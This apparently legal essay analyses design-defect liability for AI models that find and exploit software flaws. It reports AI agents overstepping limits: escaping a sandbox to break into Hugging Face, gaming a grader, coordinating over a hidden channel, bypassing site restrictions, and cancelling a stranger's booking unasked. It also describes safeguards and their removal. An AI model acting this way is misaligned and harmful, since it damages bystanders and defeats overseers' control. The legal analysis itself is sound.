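# Design defect liability for AI models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities

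## How cyber-capable models cause harm, and what a design defect is

Design defect liability is the part of product liability law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a flaw in its product's design, which every unit made to that design shares. Courts developed most of this law in cases about cars, ladders, machine tools and medicines. It is unclear how well it suits an AI model that can find weaknesses in other people's software and use them to break in. The rules come mostly from state courts in the United States and from legislation in the European Union, most recently Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

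A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading a customer database. An exploit is a way to take advantage of it. A cyber-capable model can find vulnerabilities and exploit them with little or no human help. It usually works as an agent, meaning a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out tasks with many steps. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release it.

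### What the models can do

Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and the evidence for a recent jump is much better for exploiting. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, reviews the public record on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

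Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws on which the best models still had room to improve, so it counted the vulnerabilities that organisations reported. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so some of the increase may only reflect more effort spent searching. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, after the maintainers had already run other AI scanners over the code. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were also good at finding flaws, and that the newer one mainly wasted less of defenders' time on false reports.

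Courts should focus on the jump in models' ability to build exploits, because a security flaw causes harm only if someone can exploit it. This ability also has a legitimate use, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

Those figures are already half a year old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and shortened that to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk because two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built.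 KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that nobody had planted a flaw in the exercise.

Attackers also use the technology. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed much of the rise to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against government, police and critical infrastructure since at least October, and the US cyber security agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the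 FBI named no victims, gave no count, and said people still choose the targets and supervise the work. The autumn attacks are therefore mostly old crimes committed faster and at lower cost, and they are little guide to what the same attackers would do with the strongest models.

### How a developer makes a model

A conventional program follows instructions that programmers wrote. A model's output for any input depends instead on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody writes by hand. The developer starts with more or less random parameters and runs a huge body of text and code through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the model's prediction of the next word. With enough repetition, the model predicts well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts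 the parameters to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The developer chooses the data, the tasks and the scoring rule, but training also produces abilities and habits that nobody specified and that may stay unknown until someone tests for them. Skill at attacking software largely develops together with skill at reading and repairing it.

Developers then add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that screen inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous, and monitor accounts for abuse. Only the refusals are built into the model's parameters, and a person with a copy of the parameters can remove the refusals with further training. The classifiers and monitoring protect people only while the model runs on computers controlled by the developer or someone equally careful.

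### Four cases

Four fact patterns cover most of the ways in which a model of this kind can injure an outsider:

- Customer misuse: a criminal gains access to a model that runs on the developer's servers and directs it at a victim.
- The user's agent: a person gives an agent a lawful errand, and the agent breaks into a system to finish it.
- The internal test: a developer tests a model, and the model breaks into an outside company.
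- The open-weight attack: an unknown attacker downloads a model whose parameters anyone can run and alter, and uses it on private hardware.

Customer misuse is the most like ordinary crime. The attacker means to do harm, and the developer can see the requests, refuse them and close the account. The illegal resale that the NCSC described complicates this, because the account holder may look respectable while the actual user is unknown to the developer.

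A user's own agent can cause harm, as an Australian case shows. In August 2026 ABC News reported that a man had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant ran Anthropic's Claude through an agent platform called OpenClaw, according to AusCERT (2026), a cyber security response team. It found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes further ahead than the system was supposed to allow. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that when the man asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one customer could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger from the list. A public advisory from Australia's signals directorate, ASD (2026), noted that the user had not explicitly approved that step and the agent could not reverse it. These are press reports, not court findings, and losing a place in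 a gym class is a trivial injury. The difficulty is the number of possible defendants. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user. The developer of the booking system could be another, because the system let customers cancel each other's reservations.

When someone uses an open-weight model in an attack, the developer can't see the attack or shut off the model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies as an admission that nobody can restrict strong hacking ability to benign users any longer. ARTEX, an open-source testing tool that attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026, shows how hard it is to recall anything downloadable. It disappeared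 from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that a later count found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belonged to researchers. ARTEX is the software around a model, not a model itself, but a model's parameters are just as easy to copy.

### The internal test: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion by a cyber-capable model happened during a developer's own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software when the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. One was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers in a protected form. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity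 to the research model.

OpenAI ran the test itself. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability, so it left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk activity and used versions of the models that refused less. The remaining safeguard was a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted.

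According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts belonging to users of other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and notify law enforcement. The harm consisted of exposed data and the cost of the response, with no bodily injury.

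A negligence claim would depend on the dates. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew of and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. On 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received its own decisive alert on 19 July. Its staff linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

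OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the people who led the July response did not yet understand the agents' messages to one another. A public interest law group has since sued the company over the incident, Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

The models attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack it. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but carried on for days because they had read online that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

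OpenAI traced part of this conduct to training. Elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the scoring then reinforced it. This may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. It is probably the closest thing in the record to a fault in the model's design, rather than in how people ran the test.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. At that point they did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, and a victim in that position does not know which developer to sue.

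### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. The usual classifiers and monitoring were off here too, though the models kept their safety training.

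The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. For much of the time, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live company data. In another, malicious code that a model published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

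The three models involved behaved differently as evidence mounted that they were in real systems. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its system was real and kept going. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal test model, stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents, and that seems right. Still, the fact that another model from the same developer stopped would be relevant to a claimant who has to show that a safer model was feasible.

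Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. The wording matters legally because an operational failure suggests carelessness in running a test, while an alignment failure suggests something wrong with the model. A court would not have to accept the company's label, particularly for the model that carried on.

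Anthropic later reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, the July review had missed a batch of transcripts. On 9 October, Anthropic reported a group of milder cases, some of them on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real site, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. The company judged the real-world effect minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

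### Tort law and the three kinds of product defect

Criminal law is hard to apply to a break-in that no human intended. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI did. Tort law, the private law of compensation for wrongs, depends less on intent. A person who has suffered harm (the claimant) sues whoever is responsible for it (the defendant), usually for money. The two don't need to have a contract with each other, which matters here because most victims of a cyberattack are bystanders who neither bought nor used the model that harmed them.

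Most tort claims are for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The test is about the defendant's conduct. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but an attentive driver who hits one because a tyre burst without warning probably is not, even if the cyclist's injuries are the same. In a negligence claim over the Hugging Face incident, a court would therefore examine the decision of 27 June to let the test continue.

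Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable when it mauls a visitor, however good the fence was. Axios notes a central dispute over whether AI companies should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only for negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to choose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

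Product liability borrows from both. It starts from the condition of the product, and American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect, which a stepladder can illustrate. If the factory botches one weld and a rung snaps, that ladder has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design, though the rest of the batch is sound. If every ladder in the line has feet so close together that it tips when the user leans sideways, the line has a design defect because each ladder is built as the manufacturer intended and the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. If the ladder is safe only up to a certain weight and no label gives the limit, the defect is a missing warning.

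Manufacturing defects are rarely relevant to AI models, since copies of a model are identical unless a file becomes corrupted. Warnings are more relevant, but they mainly help buyers. A notice that an agent may take steps its user did not approve might have led the Australian user to supervise it more closely, but it would not have helped the stranger on the waiting list. A warning about hacking ability would only make the model more appealing to a criminal customer. A bystander would therefore have to base a defect claim on the model's design.

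A model's design is harder to identify than a ladder's, which is set out in a drawing. An algorithm finds the model's parameters, but people choose the training data, the scoring rule, the refusals, the classifiers and the terms of access. A claimant might challenge any of these, and whether the design is found defective can depend on which one. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. If true, these statements help to defend the versions that customers buy, but they also amount to admissions that a safer configuration of the same parameters already existed when the harm occurred.

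## Whether a model is a product that has been sold or distributed

American design defect law applies only to products, and only against someone who sold or distributed them. If either condition fails, the claimant has to rely on negligence or on a statute, however dangerous the model is. Many courts take their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement binds a state's courts only as far as that state's law has adopted it.

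### Whether software is a product

Under section 19 of the Restatement, a product is tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially for use or consumption. A file of parameters is not obviously tangible, but the section also covers other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

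A model that runs on the developer's servers looks partly like a service, because customers send requests and get results without receiving a copy of the model. Much of its output is also text, and American courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. It distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

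According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the law on whether software is a product is still unsettled, although some prominent recent decisions favour claimants. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In autumn 2023, a federal court and a state court in California disagreed about social media platforms. The federal judge considered the platforms' design features one at a time, asking whether each was more like a tangible object or more like the expression of ideas, and held that some are products or parts of products. The state judge held that the platforms are not products under California law, but let the negligence claims go ahead. A federal court's reading of state law does not bind the state's own courts, so both rulings can stand until a higher California court decides the point.

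*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major ruling on a chatbot. A Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a companion chatbot, took his own life. The federal trial court refused to dismiss her product liability claims. It treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The court also let her proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the decision.

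The distinction drawn in *Garcia* matters in hacking cases. If a criminal asks a model how a type of vulnerability works and does everything else himself, the developer can argue that it supplied information, as the mushroom publisher did. That argument is much weaker when an agent runs commands on the victim's machine, because nobody reads the output and decides whether to act on it. Exploit code falls in between because it is text that people use as a tool, so the aeronautical charts are a better comparison than the mushroom book.

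A court that follows *Garcia* would therefore probably treat a cyber-capable agent as a product. A state court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, might not. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025.

### What counts as selling or distributing

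Section 1 of the Restatement makes a commercial seller or distributor liable for harm caused by a defective product that it "sells or distributes". Under Section 20, this includes businesses that lease products and those that give them away to promote other commercial activity, as with free samples. California's courts have applied strict liability to companies that lease goods since *Price v. Shell Oil* in 1970.

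On this reading, a developer that offers access to a model over the internet is probably a distributor. A paying customer is much like someone who rents a machine, and free accounts promote the paid ones. The developer can argue that it provides a service rather than a product, but the chatbot in *Garcia* also ran on the company's servers.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, describes several ways a model can do serious harm before anyone has sold or commercially distributed it. An employee might steal a badly guarded model and use it in an attack. A foreign adversary might intercept the model's parameters on their way to a government laboratory for classified testing. Or a developer might decide that a model is too dangerous to release and give a copy only to a trusted outside tester, without noticing that a criminal works there. In each case, a claimant could still sue the developer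 for negligence if it was careless.

The gap for outside testers may be smaller than it seems. The selected organisations that first received Claude Mythos Preview used it to find flaws in their software, with usage credits from Anthropic. This arrangement is close to a free sample under section 20, even though the public could not get the model. The gap is clearer when a tester receives a copy only to measure the model's dangers and report back.

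Whether product liability applies to an openly released model depends on why the developer released it. A company may give away a model to increase demand for something it sells, such as cloud computing, a strategy called commoditising the complement. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable, though not certain, that this is commercial distribution. Without a commercial motive, he thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply. A claimant would then have to prove the developer's motive, which is an odd requirement because the parameters are equally dangerous in an attacker's hands whatever the motive was.

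Courts could close these gaps by interpreting "distribute" broadly. Ramakrishnan objects that this would also catch people whom nobody wants to make liable, because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. Suppose a developer publishes a defective model without any commercial motive, and a hobbyist releases a free application built on it. If the developer's release counts as distribution, so does the hobbyist's. Judges could exempt hobbyists, but each exemption would make the law harder to predict.

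### The four cases under American law

The table applies both requirements to the four cases from the previous section.

| Case | Is the model a product? | Did the developer sell or distribute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | Probably, where courts follow *Garcia*. The claim is weaker if the model only supplied information. | Yes, if the developer offered access commercially. Illegally resold access also began with a commercial account. |
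| The user's agent | Probably, perhaps as a component of the agent platform. | Yes for a commercial model. It is doubtful for an agent platform that a volunteer gives away. |
| The internal test | Probably, if its released versions are. | No. The developer was using its own copy. |
| The open-weight attack | Probably, since the parameters are software that anyone can run. | Arguably, if the release served a business purpose. Otherwise almost certainly not. |

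OpenAI's internal test does not meet the distribution requirement because nobody outside the company had bought, rented or received the copies that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran them for its own purposes. Similarly, if a car maker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue over how the company ran the test, but the company has not yet sold or distributed the car. Ramakrishnan reaches the same conclusion about internal use in general.

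The sale of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, is a claimant's best argument but probably isn't enough. The Restatement's test applies to the design at the time of sale or distribution, and the version sold to customers has stronger safeguards than the test copies had. OpenAI also says that the other model, which was unreleased, did most of the hacking.

The argument is stronger for Anthropic's incidents because the models involved kept their safety training, so a claimant could argue that the fault lay in parameters shared with customers' copies. But Anthropic was itself running the copy that did the damage, and section 1 covers harm from products that the defendant has sold or distributed to others.

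A model whose safeguards have been removed for an internal test may be the most dangerous kind, but it is also the least likely to have been distributed, so product liability is weakest for it.

### What plaintiffs have pleaded instead

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident does not require showing that a model is a product or that it has been sold or distributed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI's company and foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for what its rogue systems did.

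LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). But the statute gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case.

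LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. The law lets a private party challenge a business practice that breaks another law or is unfair in itself, if the practice cost that party money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

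LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, as Lotz reported. It does not ask for damages, which are not available under the Unfair Competition Law. To show that the conduct is likely to recur, the group points to other incidents, including an attack on the software registry RubyGems in May and intrusions into Australian government websites.

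Because LASST avoids product law, it has to prove something about OpenAI's state of mind. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", and relies on OpenAI's decisions to switch off the cyber safeguards and to set the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. According to LASST, about 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those numbers show the size of the intrusion, but they are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about it. LASST also relies on a new California law that bars the defence that the agents acted by themselves.

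LASST also argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, a theory that depends less on what anyone knew. Constantin reported that OpenAI called the incident serious and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

Four non-profits followed with a broader case in the same court on 12 November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. LASST's founder is one of their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also seeks an injunction. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), the plaintiffs want it to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. These plaintiffs too claim to have diverted resources from other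 work.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. The two development practices are letting AI systems improve themselves and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack third parties, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

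The plaintiffs call the companies' systems "unsafe products", but their claim does not depend on that description. The claim covers development as well as deployment, so it could succeed against a model that nobody outside the company has used. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Bot Mutiny had found no reported ruling.

State governments have also sued. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's unfair trade practices act and common law, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, says that motion was still pending in mid-November and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. Eight more states sued in October. California sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations and endangering public and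 private computer systems, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

Advocacy groups whose own computers nobody broke into could not have brought an ordinary product claim, and an order to stop is more useful to them than compensation, so these choices should not be read as a judgment on product liability. People who say that a released chatbot injured their family do bring product claims. For example, the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), who are suing over their son's suicide, allege defective design.

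### The European Union

Article 4 of the Product Liability Directive includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13 of the directive's explanatory preamble, software counts whether it sits on a device or the customer reaches it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The definition excludes information and the "mere source code" of software. A developer's argument that a bare file of parameters resembles source code would not be very convincing, because the model uses the parameters to compute its output when it runs.

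The EU's equivalent of distribution is also broader. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution, consumption or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. If nobody has already placed the product on the market, a company can instead put it into service, which means the product's first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Article 4 also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

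An internal test could therefore fall under the directive even though it falls outside American product law. The developer could argue that a safety test is not yet commercial activity, but this would be hard to maintain if it tested the model in order to sell it or to build the next one. A better argument is that the model was not used "in the Union", since it is unclear whether that phrase covers a model that runs on servers in the United States and breaks into a computer in France. Under Article 11, the manufacturer has to prove that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so doubts about the facts count against the developer. Hugging Face itself could not claim compensation, because the directive allows only natural persons to do so.

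Article 2 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, uploading such software to an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market unless the upload is commercial. Supplying it for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. An open-weight model may not qualify as open-source software. The recital describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Some developers keep their training code private and publish the model's parameters under licences that restrict use. If a company builds a non-commercial open-source model into a product it sells, recital 15 allows claims against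 that company but not against the model's maker.

The old law, Directive 85/374/EEC from 1985, still governs products that were already on the market or in service by the new directive's start date, so every incident described so far falls under it. A later update can bring an older model under the new directive. If the update changes the model's performance or purpose in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and makes it more dangerous, the model can count as substantially modified. The new directive then treats it as newly supplied on the date of the change. Further training that gave an older model much stronger hacking skills might meet that test.

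The 1985 directive defines products as movable goods and electricity and does not mention software, so it is uncertain, as in the United States, whether current models count as products. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A developer could cite this case if its model had only given instructions to a criminal.

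The old directive can apply to a product that its producer uses only internally. In *Veedfald* (2001), a defective fluid ruined a donor kidney before a transplant. The same Danish public authority ran the pharmacy that made the fluid and the hospital that used it. The Court held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation, although the fluid had never left the authority's control. But the patient had come to the hospital for treatment, and the victim of an escaped test model has no such connection with the developer.

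Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the new directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive against a developer, because directives bind states, not private companies. National judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If the wording does not allow this, the claimant might be able to sue the state for its delay.

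## The risk-utility test applied to a model that can hack

A claimant who shows that a model is a product and that the developer distributed it must still show that it was defective. A chainsaw, for example, can be dangerous without being defective. For design claims, most American courts use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a feasible safer design. This test is hard to apply to a cyber-capable model because attackers and defenders often want the same thing from it, a working exploit.

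### How American courts weigh a design

Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) requires a claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that a claimant who proves only the first part loses. The second part is vaguer, because every model carries some foreseeable risk.

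Scholars disagree about how many states require proof of a safer alternative design. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) reviewed the case law state by state, assessing product rules they had drafted themselves for the Restatement. They concluded that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the claimant offers plausible proof of a safer alternative. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that few courts have adopted that requirement, though most use some kind of risk-utility test.

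They are probably counting different things. Twerski and Henderson looked at what claimants had actually proved in reported cases, regardless of the rule the judges stated. The stated rule and what claimants have to prove can differ considerably. In a 2008 case about a car seat, the Illinois Supreme Court declined to adopt section 2 but then borrowed its way of weighing risk against utility. A plaintiff suing over a model in any of these states would be unwise to go to court without an alternative design.

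An older version of the test comes from John Wade, a law school dean who published seven factors in 1973:

- how useful the product is
- how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be
- whether a safer substitute is available
- whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
- whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
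- whether users are likely to know about the danger
- whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance

New Jersey's Supreme Court has relied on this list, although according to a model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts, the Third Restatement criticised it for not focusing jurors precisely enough. The two factors about users are nearly useless in a hacking case because a criminal customer who misuses a model knows about the dangerous capability and is paying for it, while the victim never uses the product.

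California's rule, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), is more favourable to claimants. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off the loader and a falling piece of lumber hit him. He argued that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and a seat belt. The manufacturer's experts replied that a seat belt would have made it harder to get out in an emergency, and that the arms would have had the loader doing a crane's job.

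The Supreme Court of California held that a claimant can win under either of two tests, one based on what ordinary consumers expect and the other a risk-utility test with the burden of proof reversed. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer knows most about the cost and feasibility of alternative designs. That reason is even stronger for a model, because the developer holds the training records and usage logs.

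Ramakrishnan reproduces the resulting jury instruction, number 1204. Jurors consider how serious the potential harm was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what cost and disadvantages that design would have had. Taking reasonable precautions is no defence, because the jury judges the product with hindsight, not the manufacturer's conduct. The *Barker* opinion expressly covers designs that are unsafe for bystanders.

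The risk-utility test can still apply when someone uses the model to commit a crime. According to notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, the claimant first produces evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The defendant then has to prove misuse, which is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable. A developer that installs filters against hacking would have difficulty arguing that hacking was unforeseeable.

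### The arithmetic behind the test

Twerski and Henderson write that section 2(b) puts the Hand formula into plain words. Judge Learned Hand set out the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a $1,000 repair would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000 and a careful owner makes the repair. California jurors get the same idea without the algebra. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), they balance the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of reducing it.

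A safer design usually reduces a risk without removing it, and it may also make the product less useful. For a model, the comparison therefore becomes

B + D < (expected loss without the safeguard) − (expected loss with it)

where B is now the cost of building and running the safeguard, and D is the value that legitimate users and the people they protect would lose. When the left side is smaller, the alternative design is worth having and its absence points to a defect.

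This is a marginal comparison between the model as sold and the same model with one change. Twerski and Henderson contrast it with an aggregate comparison, which asks whether a whole product category does more harm than good. They feared that aggregate comparisons would let judges ban products like alcohol. With cyber-capable models, an aggregate comparison may instead be too lenient. A model could do so much good overall that a jury would forgive the developer for omitting a cheap safeguard. Instruction 1204 leaves some room for this mistake, because its final question is whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the alternative design appears only among the listed factors.

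The law supports counting D. In *Barker*, the court drew on *Self v. General Motors* (1974), an earlier case about a badly placed fuel tank. Moving the tank might have prevented the explosion in that case but created a greater risk of injury in other, more common crashes. A safeguard that stops defenders from repairing their systems involves a similar trade-off, because it removes one danger and leaves another in place. Defenders' benefits are therefore part of the safety comparison, not just a matter of the developer's sales.

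Many people who benefit from a defender's work have never bought the model, such as patients whose hospital fixed its network or users of a repaired web browser. It is unclear whether their benefits count under *Barker*, whose factors include harm to "the product and to the consumer". The broader wording of instruction 1204 gives a developer room to include them. Ramakrishnan is more worried about the victims. He argues that product law developed to protect buyers and still tends to favour them, much as car makers have favoured passengers over pedestrians. A hacking case affects outsiders on both sides, and a court that counted only the attacked or only the defended would misjudge the balance of risks and benefits.

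### What the design of a trained model is

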